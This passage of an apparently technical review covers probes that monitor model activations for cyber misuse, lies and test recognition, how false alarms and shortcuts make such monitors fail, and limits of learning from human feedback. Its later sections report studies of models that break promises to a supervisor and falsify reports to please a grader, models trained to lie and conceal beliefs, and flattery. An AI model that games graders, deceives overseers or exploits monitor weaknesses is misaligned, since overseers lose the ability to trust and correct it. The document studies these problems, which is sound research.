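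In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe probes that use the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They tested the probes on short prompts and on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, which they made by adding code to a request. The table compares four probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash when it is asked to judge the text.

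| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms, harmless security questions | False alarms, long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 11.4% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, trained on short prompts | 10.0% | 87.9% | 10.1% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 7.0% | 1.2% |
| Rolling-window probe, trained on short prompts | 8.6% | 3.0% | 6.7% | 1.2% |
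| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 14.1% | 0.7% |

The linear probe fails on long prompts because it averages over all the tokens. A harmful request that takes up 90 of 900,000 tokens contributes only one ten-thousandth of the average. An attention probe averages with learned weights, but weights learned on short prompts didn't pick out the request among so much code. The rolling-window probe scores ten tokens at a time and keeps the highest score, so the surrounding code can't dilute the signal.

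In the clearest case of a badly trained probe, the probe missed 87.9% of the long attacks. The same kind of probe missed 1.3% when trained differently, so the activations must have held the information needed to detect the attacks.

It was also a fairly easy case, because each harmful request was in one piece. In another test, conversations began innocently and became malicious only over several turns. The rolling-window probe missed 26% of these and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14%, although Gemini raised more false alarms on similar harmless conversations (20%, compared with 11% for the probe). A danger that is apparent only from several remarks together may be harder to detect from a short window.

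Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, use a probe that updates a small memory at every token instead of relying on short windows. The probe reads activations from Reflection AI's Beam-501B. They trained it on over a million labelled chunks of long sessions in which a model writes and runs code. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless sessions, it caught 93.1% of harmful chunks in new sessions and flagged 5.4% of the harmless sessions. Kimi K3, a language model that read the text, caught 72.7% with its threshold set the same way.

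The probe was trained on labels that another language model produced by answering a series of questions about each chunk, whereas Kimi K3 had one attempt with general instructions. The gap therefore doesn't mean that the text lacked the information.

On other data, the probe's results varied:

- In 3,217 harmless coding sessions, it raised a false alarm in 0.56%. Kimi K3 did so in 0.03%, though it judged whole sessions and not each token.
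- On single requests about security, it caught 78.7% of the harmful ones and flagged 5.7% of the harmless ones. Kimi K3 caught 75.5% and flagged 2.9%.

When Alfano and colleagues compared the classifiers on the single requests at equally low false-alarm rates, the language models did better than the probe. The probe's advantage was therefore limited to sessions like those it was trained on. Its accuracy was still rising when the training data ran out at about a million chunks, so some of its misses probably came from too little training.

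### Lies

A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, so researchers need to know what a model believes before they can test a lie detector on it. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) gives the example of a model trained to say that the sky is green. The model might still believe the sky is blue, it might now believe the sky is green, or it might have learned the sentence as a reflex. The paper surveys seven families of models that other researchers had trained to lie or keep secrets, and finds little evidence that most of these models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding, so a probe may find no lie in them because they aren't lying.

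Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute therefore trained 13 models whose written reasoning stated the hidden belief. One model's hidden belief was that its user was a woman. It chose feminine endings when translating her sentences into French, but denied knowing her gender when she asked. For comparison, they prompted 31 ordinary open models to lie about trivia that the models could answer correctly.

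Each detector had a threshold at which it would flag 1% of ordinary replies. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest replies not flagged, so guessing gives 0.5. The table shows median results for the models trained to lie and for the original models when prompted to lie.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
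|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the statement itself | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

For trained lies, the balanced accuracy of the probe on the statement itself was little better than chance. But its AUROC was 0.75, so its scores still tended to be higher for lies than for honest replies. Part of the failure therefore came from the threshold, which didn't suit the new models.

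To find out whether training had caused the rest of the drop, Cooney and colleagues prompted the original models to hide the user's gender in the same way. The probe on the statement did badly here too, so it had trouble with this style of lying whether the model was trained or prompted to do it. The probe on the follow-up answer scored 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that training had changed the signal it relied on. A language model that read the liars' written reasoning scored 0.82 on trained lies, but the researchers had kept only replies in which the reasoning revealed the belief, which gave it an advantage.

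The choice of threshold can distort a probe's reported detection rate. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that a probe caught at least 96% of lies at a 1% false-alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues later found a discrepancy in the published code for setting the threshold, and correcting it lowered the figure to 73.2%.

Liars' Bench, released in 2025, contains 72,863 lies and honest replies from four models. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) reports that in the part made up of hazardous questions, only a probe trained on the benchmark itself detected the lies. Either the other probes missed a signal that was available, or the successful probe relied on some quirk of the benchmark. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) tests whether a detector has learned a pattern of phrasing instead of deception. It also notes that detectors often fail on new types of lie, especially when nothing in the transcript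 gives the lie away.

### Recognising a test

Developers often invent dangerous situations to test how a model handles them. If the model can detect that a situation is invented, its behaviour in the test may not reliably predict its behaviour elsewhere.

Several groups have trained probes to distinguish prompts written for tests from prompts in ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) tried this on 35 open models. In most of them, the signal was strongest before the middle layer. The highest AUROC was 0.86, in a Llama model with only 1 billion parameters. That figure is for the best layer, so it is somewhat inflated if the researchers chose the layer by its score on the same data. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) chose its threshold on the same dataset it used for scoring. This doesn't affect AUROC, but it would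 make a false-alarm rate measured at that threshold look too low.

It is harder to tell what these probes detect. Test prompts often differ from ordinary ones in length and format, and a probe might detect only those differences. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) therefore compared its probes with classifiers based on prompt length or special tokens, and with random directions. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) built its probe from 16 pairs of prompts matched in style, length and topic. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) uses "evaluation awareness" only for information that separates the two kinds of prompt in its benchmark.

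Matched pairs still differ in the words that indicate a test, such as an explicit mention of a benchmark. A probe could learn to detect talk about tests without detecting whether the model represents its own situation as a test. Prompts from real users who want help writing an exam or a benchmark would separate the two, because they contain many words about testing even though nobody is testing the model.

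### Missing information or a badly trained probe?

The largest failures were in probes trained to detect malicious requests. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that these probes were more than 98% accurate on data like their training examples, but their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on other datasets. It concludes that the probes had learned superficial patterns.

These results don't show that the models lacked information about harm. Training a probe finds the direction that best separates the training examples. If all the malicious examples are commands and all the harmless ones are questions, the probe can separate them by detecting commands, and it will then miss a malicious question. The model may still represent harmfulness well in another direction that wasn't needed to separate those examples.

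Retraining the probe on some of the new cases is the most direct check, and it recovered much of the lost accuracy for long prompts and high-stakes conversations. But a retrained probe can also pick up new shortcuts. A careful test for the overheating monitor might go as follows:

1. Write pairs of messages with similar words, only one of which describes a danger. "The monitor gets really hot when it charges" could go with "The kettle gets really hot when it boils."
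2. Train a new probe on some products and test it on others, alongside a classifier that sees only the words and a probe on an untrained copy of the model.
3. If the new probe clearly beats both, the information was there and the old probe was badly trained.
4. If it fails at every layer, ask the model directly whether anything in the message is dangerous.

A correct answer to the direct question would mean that the model's weights hold the relevant knowledge, but that the model doesn't apply it when it only reads the message. If people answer correctly and the model doesn't, that would suggest the model never learned about the danger or can't use what it learned. To support a claim about pretraining, researchers would have to run the test on a model without post-training.

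### One dangerous case in 100,000

Even a probe that reads the right signal can be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Suppose one message in 100,000 is dangerous, and a probe has a detection rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. Out of 10 million messages:

| | Number of messages | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 100 | 99 |
| Harmless | 9,999,900 | 99,999 |

Only 99 of the 100,098 alarms are correct, or about one in 1,000. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000.

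When dangerous messages are rare, most of a probe's alarms can be false. This doesn't show up in a test set where half the cases are dangerous, as in the tests by McKenzie and colleagues. On such a set, a probe that catches 43% of dangerous cases and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones is right in about 98% of its alarms. If one message in 100,000 were dangerous, the same probe would be right in about one of every 2,300 alarms.

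The probe is informative despite its many false alarms. An alarm from the 99% probe makes danger about 100 times as likely as it was before the alarm. Measured by mutual information, the probe's output removes about 36% of the uncertainty about whether a message is dangerous. In a balanced test set, it would remove 92%.

For this reason, companies often use a probe as a first filter. Suppose a slower classifier checks every alarm and confirms 90% of the real dangers and 1% of the false alarms. About 89 real dangers and 1,000 false alarms remain, so one alarm in 12 is correct. This assumes that the two classifiers make independent mistakes, but they will often wrongly flag the same messages. Still, Kramár and colleagues found that a probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash together made fewer errors than either alone when Gemini handled the 8% of cases about which the probe was least certain, though the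 uncertainty in that comparison was large.

Long conversations produce more false alarms because the probe runs more checks. Gao calculates that if each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, ten independent checks have a 40% chance of at least one.

Gao also shows that a probe with a high AUROC can fail when false alarms have to be rare. One probe predicted whether an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B would follow instructions that someone had planted in its data. Its AUROC was 0.92, but with a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed them. The probe usually scored dangerous cases above harmless ones, but a few harmless cases scored as high as the highest-scoring dangerous ones. On the same task, two other monitors produced 19% to 20% false alarms at thresholds meant to allow 10%, because the test cases differed from the ones used to set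 the thresholds.

Very low false-alarm rates are also hard to verify. To set a threshold that keeps the rate below α with 95% confidence, researchers need at least log(0.05)/log(1 − α) independent harmless cases. That is 59 cases for a 5% rate, 299 for a 1% rate, and about 300,000 for a rate of one in 100,000. Someone also has to make sure that all of the cases are harmless.

### Familiar dangers and rare ones

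A detection rate is an average over the dangers in a test set. Suppose 990 of a set's 1,000 dangerous cases are about hacking or weapons and 10 are about overheating products. A probe that misses all 10 overheating cases but catches the rest has a detection rate of 99%.

Reporting results separately for each kind of danger would reveal this failure, but only with enough examples of each. To be 95% confident that a probe catches at least 90% of a particular kind of danger, researchers would need to see it catch 29 independent examples in a row. If that kind appears once in 100,000 messages, they would have to read about 2.9 million messages to find 29 examples.

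So researchers mostly write their own examples or have language models write them, and the examples cover dangers that somebody has already thought of. Alfano and colleagues, for example, started from two public catalogues of hacking techniques. They left out of their test any chunks that the labelling model couldn't classify with certainty, and McKenzie and colleagues left out cases with middling scores for how much was at stake. Leaving these out makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes cases like a brief remark about heat, which one reader might take as a warning and another as small talk.

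OpenAI has tried to test its safeguards against unprecedented dangers. According to its *GPT-5.6* system card, the company wrote four secret scenarios of new biological threats, which biology experts had helped imagine, and used them to develop six test tasks. The safeguards caught 93.5% of the key prompts from people attempting these tasks. This figure is for the safeguards together, not for a probe alone.

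Well-known dangers also come up often in training text, so a model might have a separate feature for each. A probe that detects these dangers could be relying on those features or on a general concept of danger. Only the general concept would help it detect the danger of a product that nobody has written about.

Researchers could tell these possibilities apart by leaving whole kinds of danger out of a probe's training data and then testing the probe on them. With a model whose training corpus is public, such as OLMo 2, they could also count how often each kind appears in the corpus. If the probe still reliably detected kinds that the corpus hardly mentions, the model would probably have learned something general about danger. If detection was worse for rarer kinds, and a probe trained on those kinds did no better, the failure would more likely come from the model than from the probe.

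## Does training on human feedback restore what pretraining dropped?

In next-token training, misreading what someone wants or overlooking a danger counts no more than any other bad prediction. Post-training changes what counts as a mistake. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies to the same request. Developers train a reward model, usually a language model that outputs a score instead of text, to score the preferred reply higher. They then train the assistant to write replies that score well, while keeping it fairly close to the model it started as.

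In rate-distortion terms, the developers have chosen a new distortion measure. In pretraining, retaining the customer's order number reduced the loss by far more bits than retaining her wish for action. When people compare a reply that repeats the number but ignores her wish with one that offers a refund, most will probably pick the refund, so the preferred reply now depends on her wish.

Feedback could help by adding information to the model, making information it already has easier to use, or changing which information determines its replies.

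### How much feedback can add

Training on human feedback can't add anything to a customer's message, and the pretrained model's activations already contain everything the message reveals about her goal, at least in Shannon's sense of information. For a particular customer, this training can only change how well the later layers extract her goal and how much that goal affects the reply.

Feedback can add general knowledge about people to the weights, such as the fact that customers with a deadline often prefer a refund to a late parcel. But a label recording which of two replies the rater preferred carries at most 1 bit, so a million labels carry at most a million bits. These would fit in 500,000 parameters at 2 bits each, or about 0.006% of an 8-billion-parameter model. Scoring millions more replies with the reward model doesn't raise this limit, because its scores reflect only the labels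 and its own pretraining.

Galatolo and Beloucif used probes to read preferences from models, and this worked about as well on pretrained models as on post-trained ones. But Conklin and colleagues' estimates of preference information rose after post-training, though not in every model family.

### Six training methods compared

Whether preference training makes existing information easier to read seems to depend on the method. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) applied six methods to three small models and trained linear probes at every layer to tell preferred replies from rejected ones. They also had GPT-5.4-mini rate each model's answers on MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of 10. The table shows the results for two of the models.

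| Method | What it does | Preferences readable by a linear probe | Llama 3.2 3B score | Qwen3 4B score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 6.33 | 7.35 |
| KTO | Learns from single replies marked good or bad | More | 6.31 | 7.28 |
| GRPO | Rewards replies that beat others to the same prompt | More | 6.36 | 7.35 |
| PPO | Raises the reward model's score | About the same | 6.23 | 7.37 |
| SimPO | Learns directly from pairs, without reference to the original model | About the same | 6.62 | 7.33 |
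| DPO | Learns directly from pairs, with reference to the original model | Less | 6.45 | 7.39 |
| ORPO | Imitates preferred replies and penalises rejected ones | Less | 2.12 | 5.41 |

How easy preferences were to read had little to do with the quality of the answers, except under ORPO, which damaged both models. KTO made preferences easiest to read without improving the answers' scores, while DPO made them harder to read without lowering scores. With only 80 rated turns per model, small differences between scores mean little.

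Sinha and colleagues also compared the features inside each model before and after training. DPO changed the direction of many features, and ORPO weakened them. In the third model, SmolLM3, ORPO left the main feature the team tracked about as active as before, so the effects depend on the model as well as the method.

The study can't show whether feedback restores what pretraining dropped, because all three models had already been through some post-training. The preferences came from UltraFeedback, so they were mostly GPT-4's. The researchers made no edits to test which features the models use. They also used each pair twice, once with its sign reversed, so their probes could have scored too high for the same reason as Kirin's first linear probe.

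The results also matter for probes used as alarms, which may need retraining after a round of post-training. Sinha and colleagues cite earlier work in which DPO made toxic content harder to detect in early layers and moved the signal to later ones.

### From values to judgements to labels

Labels are a narrow source of information about what people value. Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, describes a chain with two steps. A person's values, U, lead to a judgement, H, and the judgement leads to a label, Y, all in some context S. Each step can lose information:

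I(U;Y|S) ≤ min{I(U;H|S), I(H;Y|S)}.

An annotator who spends half a minute comparing two replies may not think about what happens if a present arrives on Monday, so her judgement may not reflect everything she values. If she does think of it, her click on "reply A" doesn't record that reason.

Suppose the value is a yes-or-no question, with both answers equally common. If the rater's judgement reflects it correctly 80% of the time, her judgement carries 0.28 bits of information about the value. If the label then matches her judgement 90% of the time, the label is right about the value 74% of the time and carries only 0.17 bits.

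Cao uses Fano's inequality, which limits how reliably anyone can identify one of M options from limited information, to turn such losses into a minimum error. Suppose there are M equally likely things a person might want. The right response to each costs at most ε, and any other response costs at least ε + Δ. If the label can carry C bits on average, the expected cost R satisfies

R ≥ (ε + Δ) × (1 − (C + 1)/log2(M)).

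Suppose there are 1,024 possible wants, and a response has a loss of 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong. If the label carries 1 bit, at least 1 − 2/10 = 80% of responses will be wrong. For an error rate of 10%, the label would have to carry at least 8 bits.

The formula doesn't include the number of labels, and Cao concludes that more labels alone can't push the error below this limit. This conclusion assumes that each label concerns a new target, so one person's label gives no information about what the next person wants. If the same customer made 20 comparisons, each could add information about the same values. The bound also assumes that the context gives no clue to which of the 1,024 wants applies, but a customer who mentions Saturday's baby shower has already ruled out most of them. The limit therefore applies to whatever neither her message nor repeated feedback reveals. Cao leaves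 measuring real annotators' capacity to future work.

The same framework could explain flattery. Once a model has learned what it can about people's values from the labels, it can still fit the labels better by learning the annotators' habits, such as preferring replies that agree with them. The flattery researchers have observed is consistent with this explanation, but also with others.

### What a comparison leaves out

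A comparison records which reply someone prefers but not how strongly. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average benefit people can lose as a result. They measure the loss with "distortion", a term from voting theory that has a different meaning in rate-distortion theory. In voting theory, it is the best average benefit that any choice could give people, divided by the average benefit of the choice actually made, so a perfect method has a distortion of 1.

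In their model, each person values every reply at somewhere between 0 and 1, and prefers reply x to reply y with probability

1/(1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y)))),

where u is the person's value for a reply and β sets how consistently people choose what they value more. RLHF usually assumes the same formula, but with a single set of values for everybody.

Suppose a fifth of the customers who send a certain message badly need a refund today. They value it at 1 and every other reply at 0. The other four-fifths value the refund at 0 and each of the many alternatives at 0.1. With β = 5, the first group picks the refund over an alternative 99.3% of the time and the second group 37.8% of the time. Overall, the refund wins

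0.2 × 0.993 + 0.8 × 0.378 ≈ 0.50

of its comparisons. The alternatives tie with one another too, so all the comparisons look like coin tosses. Yet the refund is worth 0.2 to the average customer, and each alternative only 0.08. A method that can't pick it out does about 2.5 times worse than it could.

Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

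(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)),

which is 2.53 for β = 5. For large β the limit grows in proportion to β, so it is highest when people choose most consistently. Someone who always picks the reply she slightly prefers gives the same answers as someone who desperately needs it. Occasional inconsistency reveals which preferences are weak.

RLHF can do much worse than this limit. Its worst-case distortion is at least about β, and it can grow exponentially with β when the model has to stay close to its starting point. Nash learning, an alternative that looks for a mix of replies that no other permitted mix would beat on average, reaches the limit with or without that constraint. The exponential case is rather contrived, because it requires one reply to dominate the comparisons even though the model almost never produces it. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the compared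 replies come from the starting model.

Part of the loss comes from giving everyone the same mix of replies. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give the example of two equally common groups, each of which values only one of two replies. Any fixed mix is worth 0.5 on average, but giving each group the reply it values is worth 1. They also tested a method that uses group membership, simulating one comparison per person from people's ratings of four coffees. Distortion in the worst-off group averaged 1.08 with this method, compared with 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning. If group membership is unrelated to people's preferences, the limit for one comparison per person still applies.

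A customer's message, like group membership, can indicate what she needs. If its wording shows that she needs a refund today, the assistant can offer her one without offering it to everybody. The information about writers' wishes that pretraining kept can therefore make up for some of what the comparisons leave out, as long as post-training teaches the model to act on it.

Comparisons don't measure harm either, so a label about an overheating baby monitor counts as much as one about a friendlier greeting. Developers can compensate by collecting extra comparisons about safety, but only for dangers they have thought of.

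### Bottlenecks in reward models

A reward model has to reduce everything it detects in a reply to one number. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, found that reward models trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness often did worse than models trained for only one.

Reward models also learn shortcuts, such as favouring stylistic features that happen to accompany good replies. In *InfoRM*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to remove such features by adding an information bottleneck, which penalises stored bits. Ordinary pretraining has no such penalty.

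Liu and Shukla (2026), in *Compression at a Cost*, examined what a bottleneck of this kind removes. They trained reward models on preferences about safety, varied the strength of the penalty, and used sparse autoencoders to compare the features just before and after the bottleneck. Features that reflected spurious patterns disappeared, but features relevant to safety also weakened. On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, an ordinary reward model scored higher on average than the best version with a bottleneck.

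Ordinary reward models have recognisable safety features that could be lost. For example, *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports a feature that responds to harmful, explicit or discriminatory content.

The theory gives a possible reason for the order in which features are dropped. Suppose one reply in 1,000 contains dangerous advice and always loses its comparison, while other replies win half the time. A flag for danger takes 0.0114 bits per reply to store and provides 0.001 bits about the label, or about 0.09 bits per bit stored. Now suppose half of all replies have a chatty style that raises the chance of winning from 40% to 60%. Recording the style takes 1 bit per reply and provides 0.03 bits about the label. As the penalty rises, the best summary therefore drops the style before the danger flag. But if dangerous advice occurred only once in a billion replies, the flag would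 provide about 0.03 bits per bit stored, roughly the same as the style.

Reward models can also lose access to a distinction without any explicit bottleneck. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes reward models trained further on a narrow set of preferences. In a Llama model, the angle between the representations of sound and harmful answers at the final token shrank from 27.6 to 3.5 degrees. This happened whether the new preferences favoured harmful answers or just polite ones. In activations averaged over the whole text, the angle shrank by at most 8.5 degrees. The reward depends only on the final token's representation, so the model may still have distinguished the answers elsewhere in the text while giving them nearly the same score.

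### Does the model drift back?

If post-training mostly redirects information that pretraining stored, a little further training might undo that change. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that this follows from compression. They treat a model as a compressor of a huge pretraining corpus and a much smaller post-training dataset. Under their assumptions, training the model on a small amount of new data worsens its fit to each dataset at a rate inversely proportional to that dataset's size. If the pretraining corpus is 1,000 times larger, the fit to the post-training data worsens about 1,000 times as fast. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the stiffer one stretches less.

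The theorem covers a model trained on all the data together. In practice, developers train in stages, and the latest stage can have far more influence than its size suggests. The proof also assumes a particular distribution for the data, which the researchers list as their main theoretical limitation.

Their first experiment tested whether it is easier to train a model back towards an earlier state than forward to a later one. They saved copies of Llama models a third of the way, two-thirds of the way and all the way through fine-tuning, and collected each copy's replies. They then trained later copies on the replies of earlier ones, and earlier copies on the replies of later ones. Training backwards gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons. The gap ranged from almost nothing (0.1719 against 0.1721) to fairly large (0.2268 against 0.3229). But this result could have explanations other than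 a pull towards the pretraining corpus. The later copies had already passed through the earlier state, and the earlier copies' replies may have been easier to predict.

In the second experiment, the researchers trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe replies, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe replies were safer at first, but after the unsafe examples they became less safe than models trained on fewer safe replies. The same happened with positive and negative film reviews. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

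This shows that good behaviour can be fragile even after a lot of training. It is weaker evidence that models return to what they learned in pretraining, because the unsafe examples also directly taught them to be unsafe. Ji and colleagues didn't follow a model through its whole development, and they measured replies, so their results don't show that the model forgot anything. It may have forgotten little, since the harmfulness signal that Zhao and colleagues found survived similar training.

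### When the grader becomes the target

Much recent post-training uses automated graders that check, for example, whether a program passes its tests. What users want then affects the training only as far as the grader's scores reflect it.

Training on human feedback recreates the problem of Mara and Tom, the help-desk agents who wrote identical replies for different reasons. A model that tries to do what users want and a model that tries to satisfy its grader behave the same way whenever the grader rewards what users want, so training doesn't favour either one in those cases. When the grader is flawed, training favours the model that tries to satisfy it.

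To tell the two apart, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) changed what models believed. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, wrote two sets of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and training manuals. In one set, OpenAI's grader rewards finishing a task at all costs, while the company's leadership demands honesty. In the other, these demands are swapped. The researchers trained one copy of a model on each set, using ordinary next-token loss, and compared how the copies behaved.

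The models tested were checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a long run of reinforcement learning without safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor never to use a certain editing tool, but can't complete its programming task without it. The table shows how often the model broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing and leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse |
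|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint had already broken its promise about 87% of the time before this extra training. The rate changed more when the model believed the grader rewarded honesty, falling to 9%. On a second test, which gives the model an incentive to falsify reports, its belief about the grader again made little difference for the early checkpoint and a large difference for the late one.

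The researchers also tested four checkpoints on harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. When the grader's supposed taste conflicted with that of users or leadership, later checkpoints followed the grader more than earlier ones did. The results changed comparatively little during training when users' taste conflicted with leadership's, so the models hadn't just become more responsive to any belief about what someone wants.

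In one transcript, the late checkpoint's written reasoning recalled that leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It worked out that the honest course would fail the grader's tests, then made a promise and broke it. The model had learned its developers' wishes from next-token training and could state them when it decided what to do, but the expected score determined its choice. The researchers chose this transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often models reason this way.

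A model trained to cheat on programming tests showed a similar shift. In the original gpt-oss-120b, an open model, reversing the grader's supposed tastes shifted the model's choice between two ways of building lists toward the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points. In the version trained to cheat, the average shift was 86 points.

The evidence for a rise during training comes from a single run. The increase was clear on two of the four main programming tests and mixed on the other two, and the models didn't always recall the invented facts. Højmark and colleagues checked whether later checkpoints absorbed the documents better or reasoned for longer, and found that neither explained the results.

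These experiments measured behaviour and written reasoning, so they don't show whether users' wishes also became harder to read from the activations. Højmark and colleagues cite one experiment that did involve activations. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 reports that steering the model's activations away from its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. Steering them away from its representation of what users want would show how much that representation still influences the model.
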